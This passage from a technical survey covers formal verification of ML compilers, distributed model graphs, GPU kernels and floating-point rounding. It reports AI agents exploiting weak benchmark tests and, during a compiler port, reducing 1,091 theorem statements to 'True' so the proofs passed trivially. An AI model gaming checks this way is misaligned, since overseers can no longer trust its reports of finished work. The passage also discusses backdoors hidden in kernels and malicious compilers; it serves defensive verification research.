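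A compiler can also find its own rules and prove them as it goes. Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axon*, built an optimizer for Amazon's Trainium chips that does this with an SMT solver, again for tensors of any size. In language models, a normalization step often multiplies each row x of a matrix by a number r before the row meets the weights W. Because

(r × x)W = r × (xW)

the chip can start the large multiplication at once and calculate r at the same time. A set of 91 hand-written rules that three earlier systems used does not contain this rewrite.

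### How an e-graph compares two programs

Proving individual rules correct does not show that two whole models are equivalent, because a compiler may have applied thousands of rules in an unknown order. Many tools for comparing whole models use an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into equivalence classes.

Take a graph with three nodes: an input x, its transpose t₁, and the transpose of that, t₂. At first each node is in a class of its own. The rule "transposing twice gives back the original" puts x and t₂ in the same class:

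```
before:   {x}   {t1 = transpose(x)}   {t2 = transpose(t1)}
after:    {x, t2}   {t1}
```

The e-graph keeps both t₂ and x, whereas an ordinary optimizer would replace t₂ with x and discard the longer form, even if a later rule needed it. The e-graph also represents any even number of transposes in a row without storing more nodes.

Merging two classes can cause further merges. If x and t₂ are in the same class, then max(0, x) in one model must equal max(0, t₂) in the other, because both apply the same operation to equal inputs. The e-graph merges these results without any rule about max. This property, called congruence, lets a match near the input lead to further matches through the rest of the model.

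Equality saturation means applying all the rules this way until they add nothing new or the tool reaches a limit. To compare two models, a tool puts both graphs into one e-graph and matches their inputs and weights. If the outputs are then in the same class, the models are equal, assuming the rules and initial matches are correct. Otherwise, the models may differ, or the tool may lack a rule it needed.

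### Models spread over many devices

Large models run on many chips, so engineers or compilers have to rewrite the graph to divide the work. Suppose x = (1, 2) and W is a column containing 3 and 4, so xW = 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If two devices split this work, one calculates 3 and the other calculates 8. An operation called all-reduce then adds the parts and gives both devices the total. If the all-reduce is missing, the program doesn't crash, but the devices continue with 3 and 8 instead of 11.

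*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, which looks for such errors by comparing the distributed graph with a single-device version. Its rules would label the 3 and the 8 as partial results of 11, and an all-reduce combines partial results into a complete one. If the program adds a partial result to a complete tensor, no rule applies, and Scalify reports the line of source code that produced the addition.

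Scalify also has to deal with tensors that have the right shape but the wrong order. There are two ways to turn a 2 by 3 matrix into a 3 by 2 matrix:

```
original:  1 2 3      reshaped:  1 2      transposed:  1 4
           4 5 6                 3 4                   2 5
                                 5 6                   3 6
```

A bug of this kind in one of Amazon's frameworks mixed up the axes of an attention layer's output. Real graphs contain far too many long chains of reshapes and transposes to write a separate rule for each. Scalify instead gives every axis a symbol, follows the symbols through the two chains being compared, and checks whether one result can be rearranged into the other. This works for reshapes that merge or split axes, which are the usual kind in production frameworks.

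A single e-graph for a whole model would be too large. In one test, Scalify ran out of resources on Llama-3.1-8B when it did not divide the graph. It therefore works layer by layer and reuses its results when a later layer has the same structure. The time grows with the number of layers but hardly changes with the size of the tensors or the number of devices, because neither adds many nodes. That is why a model with 50 times as many parameters took only about three times as long:

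| Model | Layers | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1 min 40 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 2 min 37 s |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 1 min 52 s |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 56 | 3 min 1 s |

These times were measured on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory, for graphs that run on 32 Trainium cores. Zulkifli and colleagues recreated 19 known bugs from several frameworks. Scalify detected 17, and the other two arose outside the stage that produces the graph. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software.

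*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks plans for distributed training against a specification of the model. It turns the calculations into formulas for an SMT solver. To keep the problem manageable, it checks the plan in stages and replaces large tensors with smaller ones, in a way that Lu and colleagues say preserves the formal guarantee. It has verified training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion).

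According to Zulkifli and colleagues, TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter model. That figure comes from a competitor, and the tasks differ, since Scalify was tested on graphs for running a model, not training it. Scalify gains its speed by relying on 25 general rules that its developers wrote by hand, whereas TrainVerify's solver derives the equality from the formulas for the operations. Scalify's rules and the code for the operations they cover take up about 6,500 lines. Zulkifli and colleagues call Scalify sound, meaning that it never approves a wrong graph, but this holds only if every rule is true. A false rule can look plausible, as the slicing rule that works for lists but fails for matrices does.

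Scalify also relies on the compiler it checks. The compiler produces both graphs, and a modified version of it records how the inputs are divided among the devices. This is reasonable for finding accidental bugs, but a malicious compiler could supply a clean graph and run something else. Even if the compiler isn't malicious, Zulkifli and colleagues overstate their case when they write that a verified graph "eliminates the possibility of software bugs" as the cause of a model's poor performance. XLA's skipped-conversion bug, for example, left the graph correct. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that errors can occur outside the graph.

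### Two implementations of the same model

A model may also change between inspection and use because different people wrote the two programs that run it. Researchers often examine a language model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, while a company serves it with vLLM, which is faster and has its own code for each model. The two graphs can look very different even though the weights are the same.

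Hand-written rules are a poor fit for comparing two independent implementations, which can differ in ways that nobody has listed. They are better suited to checking how a model is divided among devices, because that involves a fairly small set of patterns. Entangle, another e-graph tool for distributed models, has rules such as "applying an activation to two joined tensors is the same as applying it to each and joining the results". Aerify takes a similar approach.

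Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, therefore built a tool, Emerge, that finds the rules while it compares the graphs. It runs both models on the same input and records the value of every node. Two nodes with nearly the same value are candidates for a match. If no existing rule connects them, Emerge traces both back to inputs they have in common and writes down what each does with those inputs. In GPT-2, for example, it found the rule

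linear(a, transpose(c), b) ⇔ addmm(b, a, c)

Both sides of the rule multiply a by c and add b, but vLLM and Transformers use different operations and store the weights transposed relative to each other. Once Emerge accepts the rule, it can apply it in every later layer.

Emerge checks each new rule before using it, because two computations can match on one input and differ on others. An SMT solver checks rules that involve simple arithmetic or rearrange tensors, and it can also confirm the conditions a rule needs. For example, splitting a tensor into pieces of length 512 is the same as splitting it into three equal pieces only if its length is 1,536. For operations whose formulas the solver cannot handle, such as vLLM's fused attention kernel, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs instead.

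Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge on five families of models, and it matched the two implementations in each. It took between 11 seconds, for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters, and 350 seconds, for a Mistral model with 12 billion. Scalify took less than 350 seconds on a model more than 30 times as large as the Mistral model, but it had its rules from the start and ran on different hardware. Zhan and colleagues have not tried Emerge on models with around 200 billion parameters.

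Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs in the two libraries and traced 6 to the exact operation. TTrace, which compares the intermediate values of two runs, detected 7. Emerge then found 8 unreported problems, all of which the developers confirmed. When certain fast kernels were in use, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls attention scaling. For the first Qwen model, vLLM left out a scaling step that applies to long inputs. An auditor who studied that model in Transformers would have examined a different function from the one vLLM ran for its users, even though no compiler was at fault.

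Two of the three missed bugs were in branches that the test inputs did not trigger, so the operations in those branches never entered the comparison. This could be a serious limitation for mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network. The third bug was in weight loading, which happens before the captured graph begins.

Graph capture is another weak point. Emerge gets its graphs from TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch that records the operations of a running Python program. Some of the silent bugs that Li and colleagues studied arose at this step. If TorchDynamo records the wrong graph, Emerge can produce a valid proof about that graph that doesn't apply to the original program.

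### What random tests leave open

Emerge needed 86 rules for the five models, counting a rule once for each model that used it. The solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22 passed only random tests. The tested rules mostly concern attention and other fused operations, which account for much of a language model's computation. A match that depends on even one tested rule is strong evidence that the two versions agree on ordinary inputs, but it does not prove that they agree on all inputs. Zhan and colleagues label the two kinds of rule separately and saw no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong match.

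By default, Emerge treats two values as a possible match if they differ by no more than 0.01, in absolute or relative terms. If the solver then proves the rule, a loose tolerance does no harm, because it only adds candidates. For the other rules, the risk depends on how closely the outputs must agree in the random tests, which the paper doesn't specify. If that limit were also 0.01, a kernel that always returned zero would pass whenever the correct answers were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

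A deliberate backdoor would be the hardest case. If an attacker hid a condition like ImpNet's trigger inside a fused kernel, random inputs would almost certainly miss it, and Emerge could accept a rule equating the kernel with ordinary attention. Emerge could also miss a condition visible in the graph if it used operations that Emerge can check only by testing. Neither Emerge's evaluation nor Scalify's includes a graph with a deliberate backdoor.

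Replacing the random tests with proofs would require a checker that can read the kernels, such as the one Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues describe in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*.

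## Checking kernels and low-level code

A matrix multiplication is a single node in a computation graph, but the kernel that performs it is a program for thousands of threads, which each compute a small part of the result, exchange intermediate values and wait for one another. A kernel checker has to allow for every order in which the threads might run, and it needs an exact description of the vendor's special instructions. Even simple steps can involve many threads. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel that uses 2,097,152 threads to take minimums and add them up.

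An NVIDIA GPU runs threads in blocks, usually of 128 to 1,024 threads, and divides each block into groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a block can exchange values through a small, fast shared memory. To coordinate the threads, the programmer inserts barriers, which are instructions where each thread waits until the others arrive. If a barrier is missing, one thread may read a value before another has written it. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. A kernel with a race can pass every test on one GPU and fail on another.

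Several recent checkers read PTX, the lowest level of code that NVIDIA documents. Many compilers produce PTX, so one checker can work for all of them. It also examines the compilers' output, which includes anything they added by mistake or on purpose.

### The kernels Volta accepts

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which tries to prove that two PTX kernels, usually a simple reference and an optimized version, give the same outputs for every input. No program can decide this for all pairs of kernels, so Volta accepts only a restricted class. The number of threads and the sizes of the tensors must be fixed in advance. Each thread's branches and memory addresses may depend on those numbers and on the thread's index, but not on the data. If a kernel breaks one of these rules, Volta stops with an error.

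Many fast kernels already follow Volta's rules because fixed sizes and regular memory access improve performance. In one survey that Driscoll and colleagues cite, 59.5 percent of 2,770 GPU programs accessed memory regularly. Kernels that sort numbers or pick the highest few do not qualify, because how they move data depends on the data's values. The approximate top-k operation behind the Claude miscompilation is one of these, so a version of Volta for TPUs would probably have rejected it without determining whether it was correct.

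### Softmax in two versions

Driscoll and colleagues illustrate the method with softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Language models use it in every attention layer. For four scores,

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

The naive kernel uses four threads. Thread i stores exp(xᵢ) in shared memory and waits at a barrier. It then adds up all four stored values and divides its own by the total.

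FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, uses an online version that goes through the scores one at a time. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running total, d. When a new score v arrives, it updates them to

m′ = max(m, v)

d′ = d × exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′)

At the end, yᵢ = exp(xᵢ − m) / d. This version never takes the exponential of a positive number, so it avoids overflow, and it can process a long list in pieces.

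Suppose the exponentials of the four scores are 1, 4, 2 and 1. The naive kernel adds them to get 8 and returns 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The online kernel goes through these steps:

```
exp(score):              1      4      2      1
exp(largest so far):     1      4      4      4
running total d:         1   1.25   1.75      2
```

Its first output is (1/4) / 2 = 1/8, the same as before.

Volta runs both kernels with symbols in place of numbers, a technique called symbolic execution. It runs each thread in turn until the thread reaches a barrier, and records which locations each thread reads and writes. Once every thread has reached the barrier, Volta clears the record and continues. Without the barrier in the naive kernel, thread 0 would read thread 1's entry before thread 1 wrote it, and Volta would report a race.

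For the online kernel, the first output comes out as exp(x₀ − M₃) / D, where

D = ((exp(x₀ − M₁) + exp(x₁ − M₁)) × exp(M₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂)) × exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃)

and M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the largest of the first two, three and four scores. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so M₁ and M₂ cancel:

D = exp(−M₃) × (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

The factor exp(−M₃) also appears in the numerator. Once it cancels, the naive formula remains.

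### Why one order of execution is enough

Volta tries only one order of execution. After the barrier in the naive kernel, each of the four threads still has five lines that access memory, and those 20 lines can interleave in about 11.7 billion ways.

Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order finishes without a race, every order gives the same expressions, so the other orders need no separate check. They verified the main lemma in Agda, a proof language similar to Lean. When two threads are about to access different locations, or only to read, swapping which goes first does not change the result. A series of such swaps turns any order into any other. This works only because the data cannot change which addresses a thread uses or which barriers it reaches. They also proved that every race Volta reports can occur in some order.

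Volta then has to decide whether two expressions are equal for all inputs. It subtracts one from the other, expands the result and collects the terms. For sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, another theorem guarantees that this settles the question:

p₁(x) exp(h₁(x)) + … + pₘ(x) exp(hₘ(x)) = 0 for every x

holds only if every polynomial p is zero, provided that no two of the exponents h differ by just a constant. The theorem does not cover an exponential inside another exponential, as when one softmax feeds into a second. It also concerns real numbers, so it ignores rounding.

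The specialized method was necessary because Z3, a leading SMT solver, could not decide the same FlashAttention comparisons. Z3 stopped without an answer after three seconds, or after more than five minutes when it was also given the rule for multiplying exponentials.

### Results and limits

Driscoll and colleagues tested kernels written by people, language models and a compiler. The table gives the longest check in each group.

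| Kernels | Written by | Result | Longest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven versions of a sum | People (NVIDIA tutorial) | Three rejected for races, the rest equivalent | Under 0.01 s |
| Seven matrix multiplications | People (another tutorial) | All equivalent | 2 min 15 s |
| Three versions of FlashAttention | People | All equivalent | 2 min 43 s |
| One convolution | A language model | Equivalent | 46 s |
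| Three matrix multiplications | Claude Code | All equivalent | 53 s |
| Matrix multiplications in three tile sizes | The TileLang compiler | All equivalent | 1 min 19 s |

The three rejected sums come from a widely cited tutorial. They rely on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, which NVIDIA's GPUs no longer guarantee. Volta also detected five known races in the open-source projects OpenMM and Megatron-LM, and accepted the code with the developers' fixes.

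While checking the AI-written convolution, Driscoll and colleagues noticed that GPUs can tolerate reads past the end of a shared array. In their example, 64 threads read from an array of 48 numbers. The extra threads received zeros on three generations of GPU and the program raised no error, but nothing guarantees that future hardware will behave the same way. Volta flags such reads, which NVIDIA's checking tool can miss.

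Volta's biggest limitation for an auditor is that it compares only the first block of each kernel. The tutorial's matrix multiplication divides a 4,096 by 4,096 result into 64 by 64 tiles, one per block, so Volta checks one block out of 4,096. Without tampering, blocks usually run the same code on different data, so this is a reasonable shortcut for finding mistakes. But a malicious compiler could leave the first block correct and change another. Checking every block would take about six days at the speed in the table, although the checks could run in parallel.

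Volta also does not support square roots, so it cannot check the normalization steps in most language models. It does not support the asynchronous copies that many newer kernels use to load data during a calculation either.

Vu and Tan's Racer handles entire grids of blocks, asynchronous copies and calculations that need several kernels. It found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects, and 41 of those bugs have been confirmed. Volta detected only nine of the 82. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Volta because it includes only bugs that Racer found, but it suggests that Volta's restrictions exclude a lot of production code.

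One of the bugs, like XLA's skipped conversions, could cause an error smaller than an ordinary test's tolerance. A normalization kernel stored r = 1/√(var + ε), where var is the variance and ε a small constant, and later had to recover the variance. It should have computed 1/r² − ε but computed 1/r² + ε, which equals var + 2ε. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the result is 1.00002. Racer compares exact expressions, so it needs no tolerance, but it can return "unknown" when the algebra is too hard.

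### AI-written kernels that pass their tests

Language models now write many GPU kernels, and most benchmarks accept a kernel that passes a few random tests. KernelBench, the best-known benchmark, draws five random inputs of one fixed shape, according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). Agents scored on kernel speed can exploit such a weak test, and Biberstein and colleagues write that this happens often.

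Biberstein and colleagues checked 6,988 AI-written solutions that had passed KernelBench's test to measure how many were wrong. Their tool, Dirigo, picks one position in the output and uses an SMT solver to compare the kernel with the reference there for all inputs. This works well because a bug that only rare inputs trigger often affects many output positions at once. Dirigo found 600 wrong solutions, or 8.6 percent. It proved another 1,646 correct at every position, again ignoring rounding. The remaining 4,742 have neither a known bug nor a full proof.

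The kernel with two million threads was one of the 600. It should add columns of 64 numbers, but a loop stops one step too early, so it adds only half of each column. The next operation, the activation function GELU, returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs, and with the benchmark's random data both the half sum and the full sum are strongly negative. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest error was 0.0005, against a tolerance of 0.01. If all 64 numbers were 0.1, however, the correct result before the bias would be about 6.4 and the kernel would return about 3.2. A trained model could produce such numbers even though the benchmark's random weights do not.

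Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, report a much higher failure rate. They applied twelve stricter tests to 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had accepted, and found 39.5 percent broken regardless of the tolerance chosen. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Shah and Shrestha also count kernels that fail when the input's shape changes or that return an ordinary number where the answer should be NaN, whereas Dirigo keeps the shape fixed and works with real numbers. Dirigo's 8.6 percent is more relevant for a kernel that will only run at one shape, but it is a minimum because many cases remain open. The solutions Dirigo examined come from a data set released in 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

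Better tests would help. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a fuzzer that varies a kernel's inputs and compares its outputs with a high-precision reference. It caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed the 15 correct ones. But the researchers had planted those nine bugs themselves, using mistakes they already knew about.

### Proofs written by AI

If AI can write kernels faster than people can review them, it can also write proofs that the kernels are correct. *ProofWright* (2025) presents an early system that does this, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) says that ProofWright's equivalence proofs cover only a class of kernels that treat each element separately.

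In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) modelled the GPU and defined the meaning of each instruction in Lean, once for each programming language, and checked the instructions against real hardware. A fixed program translates each new kernel into Lean, and the system then looks for races. If it finds none, an AI agent divides the kernel into segments and proves that the division is faithful. Agents also prove that the segments together compute the PyTorch reference. As with Trivet, Lean checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the agents.

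LARK's main example is a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines of PTX. In each round, the kernel loads part of each matrix into shared memory and multiplies the parts. If the barrier at the end of the round is missing, a fast thread can overwrite data that a slower one is still reading. LARK rejects the kernel without the barrier and identifies two threads whose accesses to the same location conflict.

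Zhang and colleagues also made 42 small changes that broke working kernels, and LARK rejected all of them. With the model Opus 5.5, LARK verified five more complicated kernels, including FlashAttention. It then verified nine of ten production kernels from projects such as vLLM. It rejected the tenth because one thread reads a value while another may be changing it. This race is harmless because the kernel never uses that value, but LARK does not distinguish harmless races from harmful ones.

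The proofs for the ten production kernels apply to adapted versions of the code. In nine of them, the adaptation changed the kernel's meaning slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. Such changes could matter, since XLA's 8-bit bug came from an index type that was too narrow.

LARK's proofs also leave out rounding and do not rule out writes outside the memory the kernel should use. They depend on the model of the GPU and on a Lean translation of the PyTorch reference, which an AI agent writes and the system only tests. LARK's advantage is that people can review the model and the translation once, before anyone writes the kernel.

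Koska and colleagues model more of what PTX allows, including asynchronous copies and branches that depend on the data, but this generality makes the proofs long. Their nine short programs contain 454 instructions and needed 34,034 lines of proof, about 75 lines per instruction. They wrote the programs by hand to keep them simple, and they expect optimized compiler output to be harder to verify. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) finds that some AI-written kernels are wrong even though they pass both ordinary tests and proofs over real numbers.

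### Other accelerators

A compiler for a specialized chip may replace a whole layer with one built-in hardware operation. It must then configure the chip and arrange the data exactly as the hardware requires. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Bolt, which checks such replacements against a formal description of the hardware.

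Bolt's hardest example is a linear layer on FlexASR, an open-source chip design. In the compiler's language, the layer takes a few lines that multiply, sum and add the bias. On the chip, a handful of commands start a calculation that has 27 hardware loops and arranges the data differently. The user first rewrites the software version so that its loops line up with the hardware loops that do the arithmetic, then states how the data in each pair of loops correspond. Bolt combines the two programs into one, and an SMT solver checks that they stay in agreement from step to step. The combined program has 29 loops, nested up to seven deep.

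A forerunner, Clément's validator for Halide, relied on the compiler's annotations. Bolt doesn't need them, so a third party could use it, but people must work out the correspondences themselves. The solver also works with specific tensor sizes, so each proof covers only those sizes. The method needs a formal description of the chip, which the two open-source designs in the study have.

Checking can also be part of the code generator. Amazon's Trainium chip has a matrix instruction that requires its first input in transposed form. Axon, an optimizer by Kothari and colleagues, determines that it must transpose the input first, and an SMT solver confirms that the result is the same. Axon's proofs do not cover the next step, in which Amazon's own compiler translates Axon's output into the code that runs.

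### From PTX to machine code

NVIDIA's GPUs have the same gap. A proof about PTX applies to the running kernel only if ptxas translates the PTX correctly. Lebar's fuzzer found about 80 programs that ptxas miscompiles. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that audiences at talks about GPUVerify, an earlier tool for proving that kernels have no races, often asked whether anyone could trust the GPU compiler. That question led to CLsmith, a fuzzer that found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, another GPU language.

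No published tool appears to prove that a piece of NVIDIA machine code matches the PTX it came from. One obstacle is that NVIDIA documents PTX but not the machine code, known as SASS, so outsiders have to work out what the instructions do. Another is that the machine code an auditor would need to check may not exist until the user starts the program. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that the driver translates the PTX at run time if the program contains no machine code for the GPU it runs on.

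Researchers have built some of the pieces a checker would need. Avalos and Rogers, in *EoSS*, extracted lists of SASS instructions for seven GPU generations from NVIDIA's own tools. *SFU-Sim* (2026) models a few special functions, such as reciprocals and square roots, to the last bit and follows the SASS instructions around them. Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *CuLifter*, translate SASS back into LLVM's IR, which existing analysis tools can read. They converted all 11,977 kernels they tried, and more than 90 percent of those they could test gave correct results.

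An auditor could compare such a reconstruction with the original PTX, but an error rate of up to 10 percent would cause many false alarms, and an error in the reconstruction might hide a real difference. Koska and colleagues suggest skipping the comparison and proving the SASS correct directly. The proof would not depend on ptxas, but it would apply to only one version of the machine code and would need a reliable description of what each SASS instruction does.

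## Proofs that take rounding into account

Most proofs of kernel and graph equivalence treat a model's numbers as exact real numbers. They show that two programs express the same formula, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the two programs can return different numbers. This matters to an auditor because attackers can prepare weights that turn a rounding difference into a different decision.

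A compiler can avoid rounding differences by reproducing the source program's results bit for bit, or an analyst can calculate how large the differences may become and show that they are too small to change a decision.

### A missing conversion that a proof would accept

Volta, the GPU kernel checker, models a conversion between number widths as the identity, an operation that returns its input unchanged. The XLA bug in which a fused kernel skipped two conversions shows what this can hide. The program was meant to compute

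r = x − FP32(FP16(x))

but the faulty kernel returned 0. If both conversions are the identity, the correct program becomes x − x, which is 0 for every x. Volta's method would therefore accept a GPU kernel with the same fault as equivalent to the correct one. Volta does require a kernel to read each memory cell at roughly the width at which it was last written, so it would notice some mix-ups between widths, but a conversion that goes missing between registers doesn't break that rule.

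Driscoll and colleagues chose this convention deliberately. Optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, and a checker that required identical floating-point results would reject many of them. Driscoll and colleagues compare their approach to the compiler option -ffast-math, which lets a C compiler rearrange floating-point arithmetic as if it were exact.

A checker could instead count every order of addition as an allowed behaviour of the source program. A reordered kernel would then pass translation validation. With hostile weights, however, one allowed order might give the safe answer and another the attacker's answer, so the compiled model could have a backdoor even though the proof was valid.

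### What CompCert proves

A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that everything it emits preserves the meaning of its input. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, give its central theorem, which amounts to this:

if compile(p) = a, then every observable behaviour of a is one that p allows

Here p is a C program and a is the assembly program. CompCert's developers proved this condition once for all programs. Translation validation checks much the same condition for one compilation at a time, with a similar exception for undefined behaviour.

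In CompCert's definition of C, each floating-point operation has one correctly rounded result, so the assembly program has to produce the same bits as the source. A C loop that adds up 1,024 products means ((p₀ + p₁) + p₂) + … in exactly that order, and each addition cannot start until the one before it finishes. If an addition takes four clock cycles and the processor can start a new one every cycle, the loop takes about 4,096 cycles. With four separate running totals, it would take about 1,024 cycles plus a few to combine the totals. But regrouping the sum this way changes where rounding happens, so a compiler that preserves the exact floating-point meaning cannot do it.

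The loss is smaller than this suggests for a large matrix multiplication. The example layer with 32 input rows and 4,096 columns has 131,072 outputs, and compiled code can compute thousands of them at once while keeping the order of additions within each sum. The loss is greater when there are fewer outputs than threads, as can happen when a language model generates text for a single user. Fixing the order also practically rules out tensor cores, which add several products at a time with undocumented rounding.

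A programmer could write the fast order into the source program, with four running totals from the start, and a bit-preserving compiler would keep it. The order of additions would then be part of the model's definition, so a chip that works best with a different order would need a different definition.

### Which verified compilers can handle a model?

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. Wang and colleagues moved version 3.17 from the proof language Rocq (formerly Coq) to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing AI agents that worked in parallel. The Lean version compiles C for x86-64 processors, and they tested it on small programs and six programs from the SPEC CPU2026 benchmark. To compile a neural network with it, someone would first have to express the network in C. The theorem assumes that calls to outside code behave the same in the source and the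 assembly, so if the C program called a vendor's matrix library, the proof would not cover what the library computes.

When the agents first translated the theorem statements during the port, they reduced 1,091 of them to "True", which is trivial to prove, so Lean reported no error. Other agents found the problem in a review before the main proof work began, and the team then completed all 4,908 proofs it had listed. Somebody therefore has to read what a verified compiler's theorems state, even though its users don't have to read the proofs.

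Wang and colleagues then gave an AI model, GPT-6-astra, 24 hours with each version of the compiler to make it generate faster code. On 29 small programs, code from the Lean version took 11.7 percent less time to run than code from the original CompCert, and code from the Rocq version took 2.3 percent less. The main theorem had to remain true, so the AI used methods such as duplicating loops and rescheduling instructions, which don't require changing how a sum is rounded.

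*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes another compiler written by an AI agent, this one in 34 days. This Axon is unrelated to the Trainium optimizer of the same name by Kothari and colleagues. It compiles a small language inspired by Fortran for ARM64 processors. It has proofs for the basic translation steps, while each optimization has to supply a certificate, a record of why the new program matches the old one. A verified checker examines the certificate, and if the certificate fails, the compiler discards that optimization and continues. Rinard evaluated Axon on 24 numerical loops, including a dot product and a matrix multiplication, but not on neural networks.

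Axon's proofs take it as an axiom that floating-point operations mean the same in the language and on the machine. Rinard points out one place where the proofs and the machine differ. ARM processors can multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once, at the end, whereas Axon's definitions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. A small case in BF16 shows the difference. Take a = 129/128 and compute a × a − 130/128. The exact product is

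a × a = 16,641/16,384

which rounds to 130/128 in BF16. With two roundings the answer is therefore 0. With one rounding it is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. Axon uses 64-bit numbers, where such differences are far smaller, but a proof about two roundings still doesn't guarantee the bits that the processor returns.

Testing later exposed a worse mismatch between Axon's formal model of the processor and a real one. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026), a test program ran random sequences of instructions on both. Of 8,200 sequences, 82 percent exposed a defect. Most of the causes were in the unverified code that prints the assembly, but one was in the model's rule for comparing floating-point numbers, which reversed the order of negative numbers. Under that rule −1 is less than −2, so a program that picks the highest of several negative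 logits would pick the lowest. The proofs had passed because they relied on an axiom about these comparisons. An AI agent repaired all five defects it found, which did not include the double rounding, and 4,600 further sequences exposed none.

TorchLean (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets users define a network in Lean in the style of PyTorch. The definition becomes a graph that can be interpreted over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so anyone stating a theorem has to specify which arithmetic it covers. For the operations it supports, TorchLean includes a proof that backpropagation, the method for computing gradients in training, gives the correct derivatives. It also includes definitions for attention and a theorem relating FlashAttention-style formulas to ordinary attention.

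TorchLean's compiled mode produces a graph that Lean evaluates, not verified machine code. To run on a GPU, TorchLean calls CUDA kernels, which George and colleagues treat as an external interface and explicitly do not count as verified. A theorem about the 32-bit graph applies to a GPU run only if those kernels round as the graph's definition specifies.

Liu and colleagues (2022) addressed the work of a machine learning compiler more directly. Their framework, as Kothari and colleagues describe it, uses machine-checked proofs in Coq to verify scheduling rewrites such as tiling and fusion for programs in the tensor language Halide. Some of these rewrites need not affect rounding. For example, dividing the outputs of a matrix multiplication into tiles keeps every sum in its original order, although dividing the sums themselves changes that order.

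None of the four turns a production model into verified GPU code:

| System | Starts from | Ends with | What remains to be trusted for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tensor program | Rescheduled tensor program | Generation of machine code |
| TorchLean | Network defined in Lean | Computation graph | CUDA kernels and everything below them |
| CompCert4Lean | C program | x86-64 assembly | Translation of the model into C, outside libraries, assembler and linker |
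| Rinard's Axon | Program in a small Fortran-like language | ARM64 assembly | Translation of the model, formal model of the processor, assembler and linker |

For a small network on an ordinary processor, the C route could already work. A C program fixes the order of every addition, so a software verifier can analyse the network's actual floating-point behaviour, but such verifiers often fail. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 tasks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). In one setup, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. The largest network in the benchmark had only about 170,000 parameters.

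### How large the error in a sum can be

If a compiler may change the rounding, an auditor needs a limit on how much that can change the result. Let u be the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, which is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32 and 2⁻⁸ in BF16. When a computer multiplies or adds two numbers, it returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ lies between −u and u.

A matrix multiplication consists of dot products, which are sums of the form a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ. Each product goes through one rounding in the multiplication and at most n − 1 more in the additions. These n roundings can change the product's contribution by a factor of at most (1 + u)ⁿ, which gives

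error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

and, as long as nu is less than 1,

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≤ nu / (1 − nu)

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this bound with a tiny extra term for numbers very close to zero, and checks separately that nothing overflows. The bound holds for every order of addition because no order puts a product through more than n roundings. It therefore covers a plain loop, a kernel that splits the sum between threads, and any schedule an autotuner picks.

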